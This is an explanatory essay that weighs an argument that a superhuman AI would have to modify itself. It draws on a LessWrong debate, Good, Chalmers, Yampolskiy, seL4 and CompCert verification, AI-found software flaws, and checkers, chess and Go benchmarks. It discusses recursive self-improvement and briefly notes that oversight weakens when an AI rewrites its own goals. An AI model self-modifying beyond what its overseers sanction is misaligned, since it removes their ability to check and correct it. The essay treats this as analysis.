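# Must an AI smarter than humans improve itself? The argument from imperfect software

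## What the argument says and how its steps connect

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Writers on AI have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly in connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. That work includes AI research, so an AGI could in principle work on its own design. Writers usually ask whether it could improve that design, and how quickly. A different question is whether an AI smarter than people would *have* to improve itself.

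There is a short, informal argument that an AI smarter than humans must improve itself. Software that people write is practically never perfect, so the first AGI will need changes. People can make those changes for a while, but they build AGI to be smarter than they are, and once it is far enough ahead they can no longer usefully improve it. It will then have to change itself, many times over. The argument allows for two exceptions. Human intelligence may already be close to the best achievable with a given amount of computation and data, or the first AGI may happen to come out close to it.

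*Self-modification* means a system changing its own code, weights or design, for better or worse. (A neural network's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves.) Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses the word more narrowly, for changes that bring no improvement, such as a computer virus rewriting its code to avoid detection. He distinguishes this from self-improvement, where a program might tune its own parameters against a fixed measure of success, with gains that soon shrink. He gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to run faster and is then given its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. This program improves itself, but not *recursively*, because it doesn't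 get better at finding improvements.

### Where the argument comes from

Yudkowsky (2013) announced a draft paper on "tiling" agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, on the discussion site LessWrong. Tiling agents are AI systems that approve the construction of successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals. One reader doubted that the problem was worth the effort, because people make small changes to themselves all the time and their goals do not drift very far. A defender of the paper replied that people do not make billions of self-modifications in a row, so their example proves little about a system that does. The reader then asked why an AI would need to make billions of them when humans don't.

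The number mattered because small risks add up. If each of a billion changes carries an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the system, the chance that at least one ruins it is about 63%.

One participant answered that an AI can change itself more easily than a person can, because people have no direct access to their own source code and every change takes them time or money. That is true, but another participant objected that it doesn't show an AI needs to change itself. The objector added that humans are an existence proof that human-level intelligence doesn't require billions of self-modifications. This left open whether anything smarter is possible and, if so, whether it would need them.

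The argument from imperfect software came in reply to that objection. The commenter granted that AI in general doesn't need to modify itself, and claimed only that AGI does. The commenter also said that human intelligence took billions of sequential modifications to produce, though not self-modifications, presumably referring to evolution.

### The argument step by step

Laid out in order, with two steps added that the commenter leaves unstated, the argument looks like this:

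1. An AGI that needs no modification is perfect, or so close to perfect that the difference could not matter.
2. Practically no software that people have built has been perfect in all respects.
3. So the first AGI will very likely need modification.
4. People build AGI to be smarter than they are, so at some point it will be smarter than they are by a certain margin.
5. Beyond that margin, it would not make sense for people to improve it.
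6. The AGI will still need modification when it gets there. (Unstated.)
7. If people do not modify it, it has to modify itself. (Unstated.)
8. So the AGI will need to modify itself, and do it a lot.

The list departs from the comment only in starting from a more modest claim. The comment opens by claiming that an AGI that does not need to *self*-modify must already be perfect. Taken literally, that claim leads to the conclusion once we add that human-made software is never perfect, with no need to mention human researchers or their limits. But nobody who doubted the conclusion would accept the claim, since somebody else might repair an imperfect system. The commenter evidently saw this, because the next sentences bring in a period during which people do the modifying.

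The two exceptions undermine different steps. If human intelligence is already close to the ideal (the first exception), nothing can become much smarter than people, so the margin in step 4 never appears. If the first AGI happens to be close to the ideal (the second exception), it needs no significant modification, so step 3 fails. The commenter thinks either would require a "ridiculously fortuitous accident of math".

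Are these the only ways out? A little notation helps here. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay he wrote with his fellow AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, takes human-level intelligence as a unit, 1H, and considers systems at 100H or 1,000H. Write I for the ideal on this scale, and M for the highest level at which people can still usefully improve a system. Self-modification is necessary only if

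M < I,

and only if the gap between them is large enough to matter. Suppose the ideal lies at 1,000H and people can keep improving a system until it reaches 10H. Then the last hundredfold gain has to come from somewhere other than people, and the commenter has a case. Now suppose instead that people can keep going all the way to 1,000H. Human intelligence is still nowhere near the ideal, and the first AGI may have been a poor thing at 1H, so neither exception applies. Yet self-modification is never necessary. People simply got there on the five-hundredth try.

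The commenter's exceptions cover the case where I is close to 1H and the case where the first attempt lands close to I. They do not cover the case where M is high. Everything then hangs on how far above their own level people can go on making useful changes, and the comment gives no estimate of that, only the phrase "by a certain amount". (A single scale is of course a simplification. Loosemore and Goertzel themselves concede that no precise and objective measure of general intelligence extends beyond the human range.)

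No step in the list supports the "a lot" in the conclusion either, let alone billions of changes. An AGI could in principle get from M to I in one large redesign. In the same thread, the reader who had asked the question expected an AI to replace its modules one at a time, building each new one whole. The reader compared this to the choice facing someone who wants longer arms, who could either graft on slivers of tissue one after another or grow a new pair in a laboratory and attach them. The reply was that some changes would be large and others small, which is reasonable but doesn't establish how many there would be.

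### Perfect, modify, make sense

Three expressions in the argument have more than one meaning, and the argument is much stronger on some of these meanings than on others.

"Perfect" software could mean *correct* software, which does what its specification requires on every input, or *optimal* software, which performs as well as any program could on the same hardware. A program that lists prime numbers by trying every smaller number as a divisor is correct but far from optimal, because it wastes nearly all of its running time. A calendar program that treats 2100 as a leap year is incorrect, but the error will never matter to most people now alive.

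The usual evidence that human-made software is practically never perfect is that it has bugs, which are failures of correctness. But the exceptions are about being close to the ideal, which is a matter of optimality. The number of bugs in a system doesn't determine how close it is to the ideal, since even a system full of small bugs can be close. So the best-supported premise shows that the first AGI will need repairs, but not that it will have a great deal of intelligence left to gain, which the conclusion requires. To show that, the commenter would need evidence that human-made programs usually fall far short of the best possible performance, and the comment gives none.

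Correctness is hard to define for an AGI, because nobody can write down what a generally intelligent system ought to do on every input. "Perfect in all respects" is a difficult standard too. Yampolskiy points out that improving general-purpose software in one area may make it worse in another, which makes it hard to call the new version better. If every design trades some abilities against others, no system is perfect in all respects, but it doesn't follow that every system has room for improvement overall.

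*Modify* covers at least three activities. A system can edit its code, which in a present-day language model is mostly the *scaffold*, the ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It can be retrained, which changes its weights. Or it can build a successor and leave itself unchanged. Another participant in the LessWrong thread sorted the ways people change into reproduction, education and chemistry, and thought that an AI rewriting its source code would be most like chemistry, as when a person injects a drug he has just invented. On this comparison, retraining looks like education and building a successor like reproduction.

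How significant the conclusion is depends on what counts as self-modification. A graduate student in machine learning remarked in the discussion that almost any learning is a kind of self-modification, so the algorithms of 2013 were already modifying themselves all the time. On that reading the conclusion is nearly trivial, because any AGI that learns modifies itself, quite possibly billions of times, and no argument about imperfect software is needed. Others wanted a narrower definition. One of them described a system that learns by changing its beliefs but cannot change its algorithms for thinking and deciding. The person who proposed it thought this restriction would stop the system from wrecking itself with a foolish edit, but might also keep it from becoming really smart.

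Rules and beliefs are hard to separate, though. Another participant proposed that a system modifies itself only if it changes its own table of rules, which a calculator never does, no matter what numbers someone types into it. Someone replied that a fixed machine can emulate a machine whose rules change, and then it is unclear which of the two to consider. Successors raise a similar difficulty. Yampolskiy observes that a recursively self-improving system may replace most of its source code from one generation to the next, and asks what "self" then refers to. He suggests describing such a system as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. If that counts as self-modification, the commenter's conclusion covers far more cases, including ones in which the original system never changes.

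Finally, the commenter may be using *wouldn't make sense* to mean that people would be unable to improve a much smarter system, or only that trying would waste their time, since the system could do the job better and more cheaply.

If people would be unable to improve such an AI, the word "need" in the conclusion is justified. But the premise is then very strong, because it implies that no lesser intellect can improve a greater one. The commenter's own opening remark counts against this. If evolution took billions of modifications to arrive at human intelligence, then a process with no intellect improved brains all the way up to the human level. One can fairly reply that evolution had an enormous amount of time, which no research team has, but that reply concerns how long the improvement takes, not whether a lesser intellect can make it.

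If the premise is about cost, it is easy to believe. Owners would normally not pay a team of engineers for a year's work that the system can do overnight. But then the conclusion should be that the owners would *prefer* the AGI to modify itself, and they can have reasons to pay more for human work, such as safety. A participant in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post considered a plan in which people keep improving a safe first AGI until it is superintelligent and only then ask it to write a successor. The participant doubted that this would be cheaper than solving the relevant problem beforehand, but did not suggest that people would be incapable of it.

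### Possibilities the argument leaves out

Even a reader who settles all three meanings in the commenter's favour can reject the conclusion. The most ordinary objection is that people can leave the system as it is. Most of the software people use every day never comes close to any ideal, and whether something *needs* improvement depends on what it is for. Loosemore and Goertzel mention an AGI just smart enough to be a general household factotum. A household that is happy with such a machine doesn't need a better one, however far from the ideal it may be. The commenter tries to answer this objection by referring to differences that "couldn't possibly matter", but plenty of differences could matter to somebody and still not be worth fixing. In practice, rivalry makes it unlikely that people would leave the system alone. Loosemore and Goertzel expect governments to do everything they can to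 get a fully working AGI before the other side does. If they are right, the first AGI will certainly not stay as it is, but only because people want a better one.

People might also improve the system without understanding it. The commenter seems to picture improvement as something like marking a student's work, where the marker has to know more than the student, but much engineering doesn't require that. Genetic algorithms, which Yampolskiy counts among the common kinds of self-improving software, generate variants and keep those that score best on some measure. The people who run them have to choose the measure, but they don't have to invent the winning variant or know why it wins. In the LessWrong thread, the reader who asked about the billions also suggested that people could put AI systems under selective pressure, much as nature did with human beings.

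An important objection is that selection is only as good as the measure it uses. People may be able to check a much smarter system's answers in some areas but not in others, and a test of average performance will not reveal a rare but catastrophic fault. Yudkowsky makes the latter point in his post, arguing that statistical testing is unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents the system's goals. So people may be able to push a system's abilities well past their own without being able to tell whether the result is safe. That supports the commenter's worry about what the modifications will be like, but not the claim that people cannot make any.

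*A different AI* could also do the improving, although step 7 offers only people and the AGI itself. In his survey, Yampolskiy calls recursive self-improvement direct when the system is responsible for all of its own modifications, and indirect when they come from a team of people and AI systems, or from several AI systems working on one another. He notes that mixed teams had done very well at chess and at proving theorems, and would be surprised if they had no advantage in designing AI. Which machine does the work may not matter much for the commenter's purposes, since people aren't doing it either way. It matters a good deal to the operators, because with two separate systems they can inspect what passes between them, use a weaker and better-understood system to work on a stronger one, or switch one of them off.

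The limit may also lie almost entirely in hardware or data. Yampolskiy says that almost any system gets better with more memory, a faster processor or better access to information. He does not count this as recursive self-improvement, because a system that merely receives more memory has not become better at improving itself. But such upgrades show that people can improve a system much smarter than they are by buying it more computers, without understanding any of its thoughts. Loosemore and Goertzel likewise distinguish running faster from thinking better, and regard faster hardware as the more mundane and reliable route.

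Loosemore and Goertzel's essay replies to the futurist Anders Sandberg, who had listed seven factors that might limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself: economic growth, available investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth, and delays due to the speed of light. Only one of the seven is about software. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that none of them is likely to be a serious bottleneck. They admit that some crucial physical experiments may be impossible to speed up, but they doubt that anyone can fully judge this in advance. Growing a silicon crystal looks unavoidably slow, for instance, but a sufficiently intelligent experimenter might avoid the wait with clever experiments on a very small scale. If Sandberg's other factors are serious bottlenecks after all, an AGI could rewrite its code repeatedly and gain very little, and it would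 need a laboratory or a power station more than self-modification.

Last, an AGI might need improvement that nobody, including the AGI itself, can provide. Yampolskiy considers it the field's fundamental open problem whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable one. The self-optimising program's figures of 20% and 3% illustrate how the process could end, with a system that still falls short of the ideal but has run out of changes it knows how to make.

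### Good, Chalmers, and Loosemore and Goertzel

The argument's best-known precursor is a 1965 passage by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he wrote, such a machine "could design even better machines", and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.

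Good argues that an ultraintelligent machine *could* design better machines, not that it must. He infers this from his definition of such a machine, which far surpasses people at everything and therefore at designing machines. He needs no premise about bugs, and he does not claim that people would be unable to help. He does use the word "need" in his conclusion, but he applies it to people, for whom the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention they "need ever make".

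The commenter's two exceptions, however, are a problem for Good too. If human intelligence is close to the ideal, no machine can far surpass it, and Good's definition describes something that cannot exist. If the first ultraintelligent machine is itself close to the ideal, it cannot design much better ones. Good also assumes that a machine that could design better machines would, but it may never do this, because its owners do not ask it to or because it has no goal that calls for it. If the commenter's argument worked, it would justify this assumption, since a system that has to improve itself to be of any use will presumably get the chance.

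The philosopher David Chalmers gave the idea a more careful form in 2010. As Yampolskiy summarises it, Chalmers argues by mathematical induction. Suppose that one AI system can produce another that is slightly more capable, and that each new system can do the same. After enough generations, the result is superintelligent. The induction depends on the claim, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation.

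How far self-improvement goes depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next, as two invented examples show. If intelligence starts at 1H and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the level after n generations is 1.1ⁿH, which passes 1,000H at the 73rd generation. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence keeps rising but never exceeds about 1.21H. Both series begin with the same 10% improvement, so an observer could not tell from a single successful round of self-improvement which one was under way.

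The same arithmetic bears on the question that started the LessWrong exchange. Seventy-three generations is a lot, but far fewer than billions. Going from 1H to 1,000H would take a billion generations only if each improved on its predecessor by about seven parts in a billion. That is possible if every small adjustment during learning counts as a modification, but hardly plausible if a modification means a new design.

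Loosemore and Goertzel come closest to the commenter in spirit, but they differ from the commenter on when people stop being useful. Their one absolute prerequisite for an intelligence explosion is an AGI smart enough to understand its own design. The explosion begins when a sufficiently qualified AGI "turns up for work" at a research laboratory. This AGI has to compete with the best human researchers, but it doesn't have to be beyond their help, as the comment requires, and its human colleagues are still useful. Without such an AGI, they expect "growth as usual", because progress would still depend on how deeply and how fast people can think.

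This is again an argument about cost, and a fairly good one. A laboratory that can run a thousand copies of a competent researcher will put them to work on the next version long before anyone has to decide whether the human staff could have built it alone.

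## Verified and heavily tested software: how close to perfect it gets

The argument from imperfect software assumes that practically no program people have written is perfect. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro started from much the same premise in his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (October 2007), and went on to discuss machines that improve themselves. The talk opens with a list of failures. In 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket worth $500 million blew up 40 seconds after take-off because its flight software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one. In Panama a program miscalculated radiation doses, so 28 cancer patients received too much, and eight of them died as a direct result.

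Omohundro's most useful example is a simple piece of code, about 30 lines long, in pSather, a language he helped develop for programs whose parts run at the same time. Fifteen researchers and graduate students examined the code over about six months before anyone noticed a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. This convinced him that people should not be the ones to determine whether code is correct.

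He then concluded that people should not write software at all, least of all safety-critical software, and that a machine should write it instead. Given a precise specification, the problems likely to come up and a description of the hardware, the machine would produce code that is provably correct and on average as fast as possible. If it could also reason about its own program, watch that program run and change any part of it, it would be what he calls a self-improving system. Nobody had built one yet, though he knew of at least five groups that were trying.

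The pSather story supports only part of this. Fifteen people failed to find a fault by reading the code, which is a good reason to have a machine check code, but that machine doesn't have to write code or rewrite itself. Omohundro's further claim that any AI will want to improve itself, which he also made in a paper on AI drives, is based on what an AI needs for its goals, not on bugs.

### Bugs per thousand lines

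A common rule of thumb is one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. The computer scientist Gernot Heiser uses it in *seL4* (2026), an article on reliable operating systems, though he allows that code may have improved over the past 20 years. Omohundro put the complete Linux distribution Debian 3.1 at 215 million lines, which at this rate would contain 215,000 to 645,000 bugs.

At the same rate, small programs are much more likely to be free of bugs. If there are two bugs per 1,000 lines and they occur independently, a 30-line program has a 94% chance of containing none. The chance falls to about 14% at 1,000 lines and about one in 500 million at 10,000 lines. So people write correct software all the time in small pieces, but the premise is about large programs.

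Safety-critical systems generally try to limit faults by using a *microkernel*. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, and a microkernel is one cut down to tens of thousands of lines of code or fewer. The smaller size reduces the number of faults but doesn't eliminate them. Heiser notes that commercial microkernel systems such as QNX and INTEGRITY have had critical vulnerabilities.

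The bug count for the seL4 microkernel is unusually complete. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports 160 bugs in 8,700 lines of C code. Testing and student projects had found 16 of them, just under two per 1,000 lines, which is consistent with the rule of thumb. The group found the other 144 when it tried to prove the code correct, so the real rate had been at least 18 per 1,000. The code was young and more testing would surely have caught some of these bugs, but the example shows how far a count of known bugs can fall below the number present.

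### What the seL4 team proved, and what it cost

Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the proof in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014). They worked with several descriptions of the same kernel. The most abstract specifies what each operation should do, a more detailed one specifies how, and below these come the C code and the machine code. For each neighbouring pair, the team proved that the lower version can do only what the higher version allows. The machine code therefore never does anything the abstract specification forbids. People devised most of the proof by hand, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked it.

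The result is much stronger than any amount of testing could provide. As long as the team's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash or get stuck in an endless loop, whatever input it receives. The team later proved security properties, including that users can configure the kernel to stop information flowing between programs that should be separate.

Many of the faults that the proof revealed were trivial mistakes. For example, the interrupt controller on ARM processors returns a particular value when no interrupt is active. The C code tested for that value correctly nearly everywhere, but in one place it tested for a different value. Klein and colleagues were surprised by how many simple typing errors had survived in code that was already relatively well tested. Many of these errors could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

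Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20 more, nine of which went into general tools that other projects can use. Klein and colleagues put the total at $362 per line. They estimated that a team doing the same for a new kernel would need eight person-years, about twice the effort of ordinary commercial development, at $127 per line. The industry's rule of thumb for a high level of security certification, which gives less assurance than the proof, was $1,000 per line.

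These figures are encouraging for a program of this size, but according to Heiser, the effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification. The original proof took eleven person-years of work specific to seL4, so a specification ten times as large would need more than a thousand. Splitting a system into separate modules helps, although a minimal kernel has few natural places to split.

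Changing a verified program can also take a lot of work. When the seL4 team added a feature that amounted to less than 5% of the code, repairing the proof took about a person-year, 17% of the original effort. Small local optimisations took far less, typically two or three days of proof work for each day of programming. This matters for a system that is supposed to modify itself many times, because a proof about one version doesn't automatically carry over to the next.

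### Faults outside the proof

In July 2026 the seL4 project (2026) released a new version that fixed three security faults, two of which also affected verified configurations. One of those two let a program with certain permissions crash the kernel on some 32-bit ARM processors by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. Every earlier version had this fault, and the project rated it critical. The other could corrupt a processor register when the kernel switched tasks.

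Neither fault contradicts the proof. Klein and colleagues (2014) listed both the cache operations and the code that saves and restores registers among the things they assumed to be correct, and those assumptions were false. A similar problem had already appeared on 64-bit ARM processors. The developer Indan Zupancic explained on the seL4 mailing list (2024) that the kernel had allowed a cache operation that the hardware did not, and that this normally caused only a halt. The worst fault of July 2026 let an attacker run any code with the kernel's full powers, but it was in a configuration that nobody had verified.

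CompCert, a compiler developed by the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has a similar record. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a mistake in it can break a program whose source is correct. Leroy's team proved that whenever CompCert produces machine code, that code behaves as the C source requires. The guarantee covers only source programs that follow the rules of the C standard, and Klein and colleagues point out that kernels break those rules on purpose. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested a range of compilers on randomly generated programs and found that all of them, including CompCert, sometimes produced wrong code. CompCert's errors came from unproved parts and from an inaccurate description of the target processor, and the researchers found none in the translation steps that Leroy's team had proved.

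A post on kirancodes.me describes a more recent test of this kind, in which an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, had a weekend to attack lean-zip, a compression program with a proof in the language Lean. The main theorem is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find one in the Lean runtime, the software that the program needs to run, and it also found a way to make lean-zip stop working. A passage from the write-up on jmason.ie (2026) attributes this second problem to a missing specification. The theorem covers only files produced by lean-zip's own compressor, so a failure on other files does not violate it.

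Even the software that checks proofs can be wrong. On 25 July 2026 somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. According to a security notice on Openwall (2026), both Lean's core checker and an independent one accepted it, and the result was traced to a bug three days later. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrated another Lean bug with a bogus proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. Neither bug affects seL4, whose proof uses a different checker.

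As Heiser says, nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, because their expectations are informal, and better checkers cannot change that. The seL4 team proved the kernel correct relative to a specification and a list of assumptions, and within those limits its record is extremely good.

### Rice's theorem

Some people may suspect that the premise is true because mathematics rules out perfect software. They usually have in mind Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, rather than how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. It states that for any such property, no procedure can correctly decide, for *every* program, whether the program has it.

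To prove this, suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it correctly adds two numbers. For any program P, we could then write a program Q that runs P to the end, throws away the result and adds its own two inputs. If P eventually stops, Q is a correct adding program. If P runs for ever, Q never reaches the addition. Checking Q would therefore show whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this, so the checker cannot exist. The same construction works for other properties.

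The theorem does not prevent people from proving that a particular program is correct, and a machine can check such a proof step by step. Programmers can also avoid the hard cases by writing code that is easy to reason about. The seL4 team, for instance, wrote its prototype in a restricted part of the language Haskell and proved that every function in it terminates.

Rice's theorem applies to AI systems as much as to people, so greater intelligence would not give an AGI a checker that works for every possible successor. But it wouldn't need one, because it could restrict itself to successors it can prove something about, and human engineers can do the same.

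### Old flaws that AI systems found in 2025 and 2026

Hardly any everyday software has a proof like seL4's. Most developers rely on testing and review instead, and AI systems have recently found many flaws that these methods missed. Red Hat, the Linux company, reports that in late 2025 and early 2026 an autonomous system from the firm AISLE found several vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and curl, two of the most widely used pieces of internet software. In April 2026 an Anthropic researcher using Claude Code found a 23-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel.

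That month Anthropic also announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding such flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues describe a simple procedure in which they put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code and experiment. The oldest flaw it found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

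The flaw was in the code that keeps track of which data have arrived over a network connection. The code compared positions in the data by subtracting 32-bit numbers, which wrap around when they become too large. An attacker could therefore choose a position so far away that the code treated it as both below one point and above another. This seemingly impossible combination triggered a step that crashed the machine. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues admit that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

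By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand software flaws of high or critical severity, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's effort to secure important software. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) puts the number of potential flaws in open-source projects at 23,019. According to a message on Openwall (2026), Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of only 97 that they had patched.

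Some of these numbers deserve caution. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), finds it odd that there were so few patches and complains that Anthropic will not release the details. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, writes that only one of the five problems Mythos reported in curl was a real vulnerability, and a minor one. Fort is praising a competing system, but the example still supports caution. However, professional reviewers hired by Anthropic looked at 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Fort also writes that curl's developers have since confirmed twelve more vulnerabilities, so curl was far from flawless.

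Even heavily discounted, this evidence supports the premise, because skilled people had maintained these programs for decades and the programs still contained errors. It gives less support to the rest of the argument, because the AI system that found the OpenBSD flaw was examining someone else's program, not improving itself. Anthropic also now considers verification, disclosure and patching the slow part of the work.

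### Correct, fast and good enough

Even a program with a complete proof of correctness can be far from optimal. Klein and colleagues mention VAMOS, a simplified kernel from another verification project, whose developers accepted a roughly hundredfold slowdown.

seL4 itself is much closer to the best known performance. In 2014 its verified code for passing a message between two programs took 227 processor cycles, against 188 for the fastest unverified version, so the correct version was about 21% slower. Correctness had a direct cost here. The original unverified code took 224 cycles, but the proof uncovered several rare errors, and the checks needed to fix them raised the figure to 259 before further optimisation brought it down again. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version. It just wasn't clearly worth the work.

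How fast a program can run also depends on how much memory it may use. Omohundro points out that a program usually becomes faster if it is allowed to grow, up to the extreme case of a giant table that already contains every answer. He also describes a 2002 result by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, who designed a single program that can take on any well-defined problem and, on large enough instances, runs within a factor of five of the fastest program for it. Hutter's program spends part of its time searching for proofs that some other method is better, and switches when it finds one. Omohundro concedes that this isn't directly practical, but it shows that a program designed by a human isn't necessarily far from optimal.

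A program can also contain a bug for years without needing any repair. FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, divides each frame into numbered slices and reserves the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". In 2003 its developers overlooked that a real slice could have the same number. The mistake was harmless until a rewrite in 2010 allowed an attacker to crash the program with a frame of 65,536 slices. Ordinary video has only a handful per frame. Mythos Preview found the flaw 16 years after the rewrite, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily have used it to do more than cause a crash. Someone who used FFmpeg only to watch their own videos would have lost nothing by leaving the bug unfixed.

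It isn't clear what would count as a bug in a neural network's weights. The program that multiplies the weights together can contain ordinary bugs, and engineers could in principle prove it correct. But the weights come from training, and no specification defines what any one of them should be. Researchers can sometimes prove narrow properties of a network, for example that small changes to an image will not alter its label, but general intelligence is not that kind of property. Developers can find that a model gives bad answers and train it further, but they can't use a rate of bugs per 1,000 lines of code to estimate how much they could gain.

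## Checkers, chess and Go: how far the best humans were from best play

The first exception to the argument from imperfect software is that human intelligence may already be close to the ideal. Nobody can measure how close it is for intelligence as a whole. In some board games, though, computers can work out the best possible move, which makes it easy to check how often the best human players found it.

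### Checkers

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The group, at the University of Alberta, had worked on the problem on and off since 1989. It first determined the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all, starting with one piece and working up. It then searched forward from the opening until each line of play that mattered for the proof reached one of these positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, most of which the group never had to examine. The resulting program cannot lose from the starting position, but it does not have a guaranteed best move for every position that could arise.

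The best human checkers player was almost certainly Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor who dominated the game from the 1950s until the 1990s. *Marion Tinsley* (Schaeffer, 1996) counts seven losses in thousands of games over the last 45 years of his life. *A Checkered Career* (Sports Illustrated, 1992) also counts seven, starting from 1948. The 2007 paper counts only three losses between 1950 and 1991, while the 1996 essay implies five, because it numbers his two losses in 1992 as the sixth and seventh.

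Losses undercount mistakes, however. Most of Tinsley's opponents played for a draw and would not have exploited a small mistake. Schaeffer's program Chinook took more risks, and in a 39-game match in 1992 Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. Since best play leads to a draw, he must have made a losing mistake in each of the two games he lost, about 5% of the total, assuming that the openings, which are chosen by lot, had not already put him in a losing position. He may also have made mistakes that Chinook missed.

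If a perfect player beat Tinsley in 5% of games and drew the rest, Tinsley would score 47.5%. Chess's Elo rating system converts expected scores into points, so that a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. On that scale, the perfect player would be only 17 points better than Tinsley. Even if the perfect player won a fifth of the games, the gap would be just 70 points.

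So in checkers the best human was close to perfect play. He also seems to have needed little calculation. In a 1990 game, Schaeffer had just played Chinook's tenth move when Tinsley told him he would regret it. Chinook was searching 20 moves ahead and rated its own position as better, but it lost. It would have had to search 60 moves ahead to detect that it was losing. Schaeffer attributes this judgement to experience, and one acquaintance said that the young Tinsley had studied checkers eight hours a day, five days a week. Human experts as a group also did well. They had suspected for decades that the game was a draw, and when the Alberta group compared its main lines with published human analysis, it found only unimportant errors in the human work.

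None of this is strong evidence about general intelligence, because even a vastly superior intellect can only draw at checkers against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Many children play noughts and crosses perfectly, but that doesn't show that their general intelligence is close to ideal. Schaeffer said in Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* that nobody alive could beat the full checkers program, but that a person who played a perfect game might draw. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) uses checkers as its example of a problem that leaves no room for improvement once somebody has solved it completely.

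### Chess

The number of positions in chess is roughly the square of the number in checkers, and nobody is close to solving the game. But computers have solved every position with only a few pieces left and recorded the outcome of each, with best play, in *tablebases*. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a six-piece tablebase to check the moves of some of the strongest players in the world. From about a million tournament games, they took 880,000 positions in which the player to move was not already lost. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, assuming best play afterwards.

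How often a player blunders depends heavily on how many blunders are available. Let β be the fraction of legal moves that are blunders. Someone who moved at random would blunder with probability β. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple model describes real players fairly well, in which a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. The chance of a blunder is then

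β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit was c ≈ 100 for the tournament players and c ≈ 15 for amateurs on the internet. For a perfect player, c would be infinite. When half the moves are blunders, a tournament player chooses one about 1% of the time and an amateur about 6% of the time. When nine moves in ten are blunders, the tournament player's rate rises to about 8%. Over 20 positions in a row where half the moves are blunders, a tournament player has an 18% chance of blundering at least once, if errors are independent.

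The comparison between the two groups is not quite fair, since many of the amateurs had three minutes for a whole game. The formula also hides a few common positions in which the stronger amateurs blundered more often than the weaker ones, which the researchers could not explain as clever strategy. But the tablebase is exact, so the moves counted as blunders are real errors rather than differences in style, and even world-class players sometimes throw away a won or drawn position with only six pieces on the board.

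With a full board there is no such exact standard, so the best available comparison is with chess programs. Rating lists put the strongest programs at around 3,600, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. A gap of 718 points gives the human an expected score of 1.6%, or about three draws and 97 losses in 100 games. The programs get their ratings mostly by playing one another, so the two scales line up only roughly. Nobody knows what rating perfect play would have, but it would be at least as high as the programs', so the best people are at least that far from it, compared with about 17 points for Tinsley.

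### Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. The following year the company introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. DeepMind rated the version that had beaten Lee at 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, at 5,185. With that gap, the older version should win about one game in 4,100. An intermediate version, AlphaGo Master, was rated 4,858 and lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, so even a program far above Lee's level had a lot of room for improvement.

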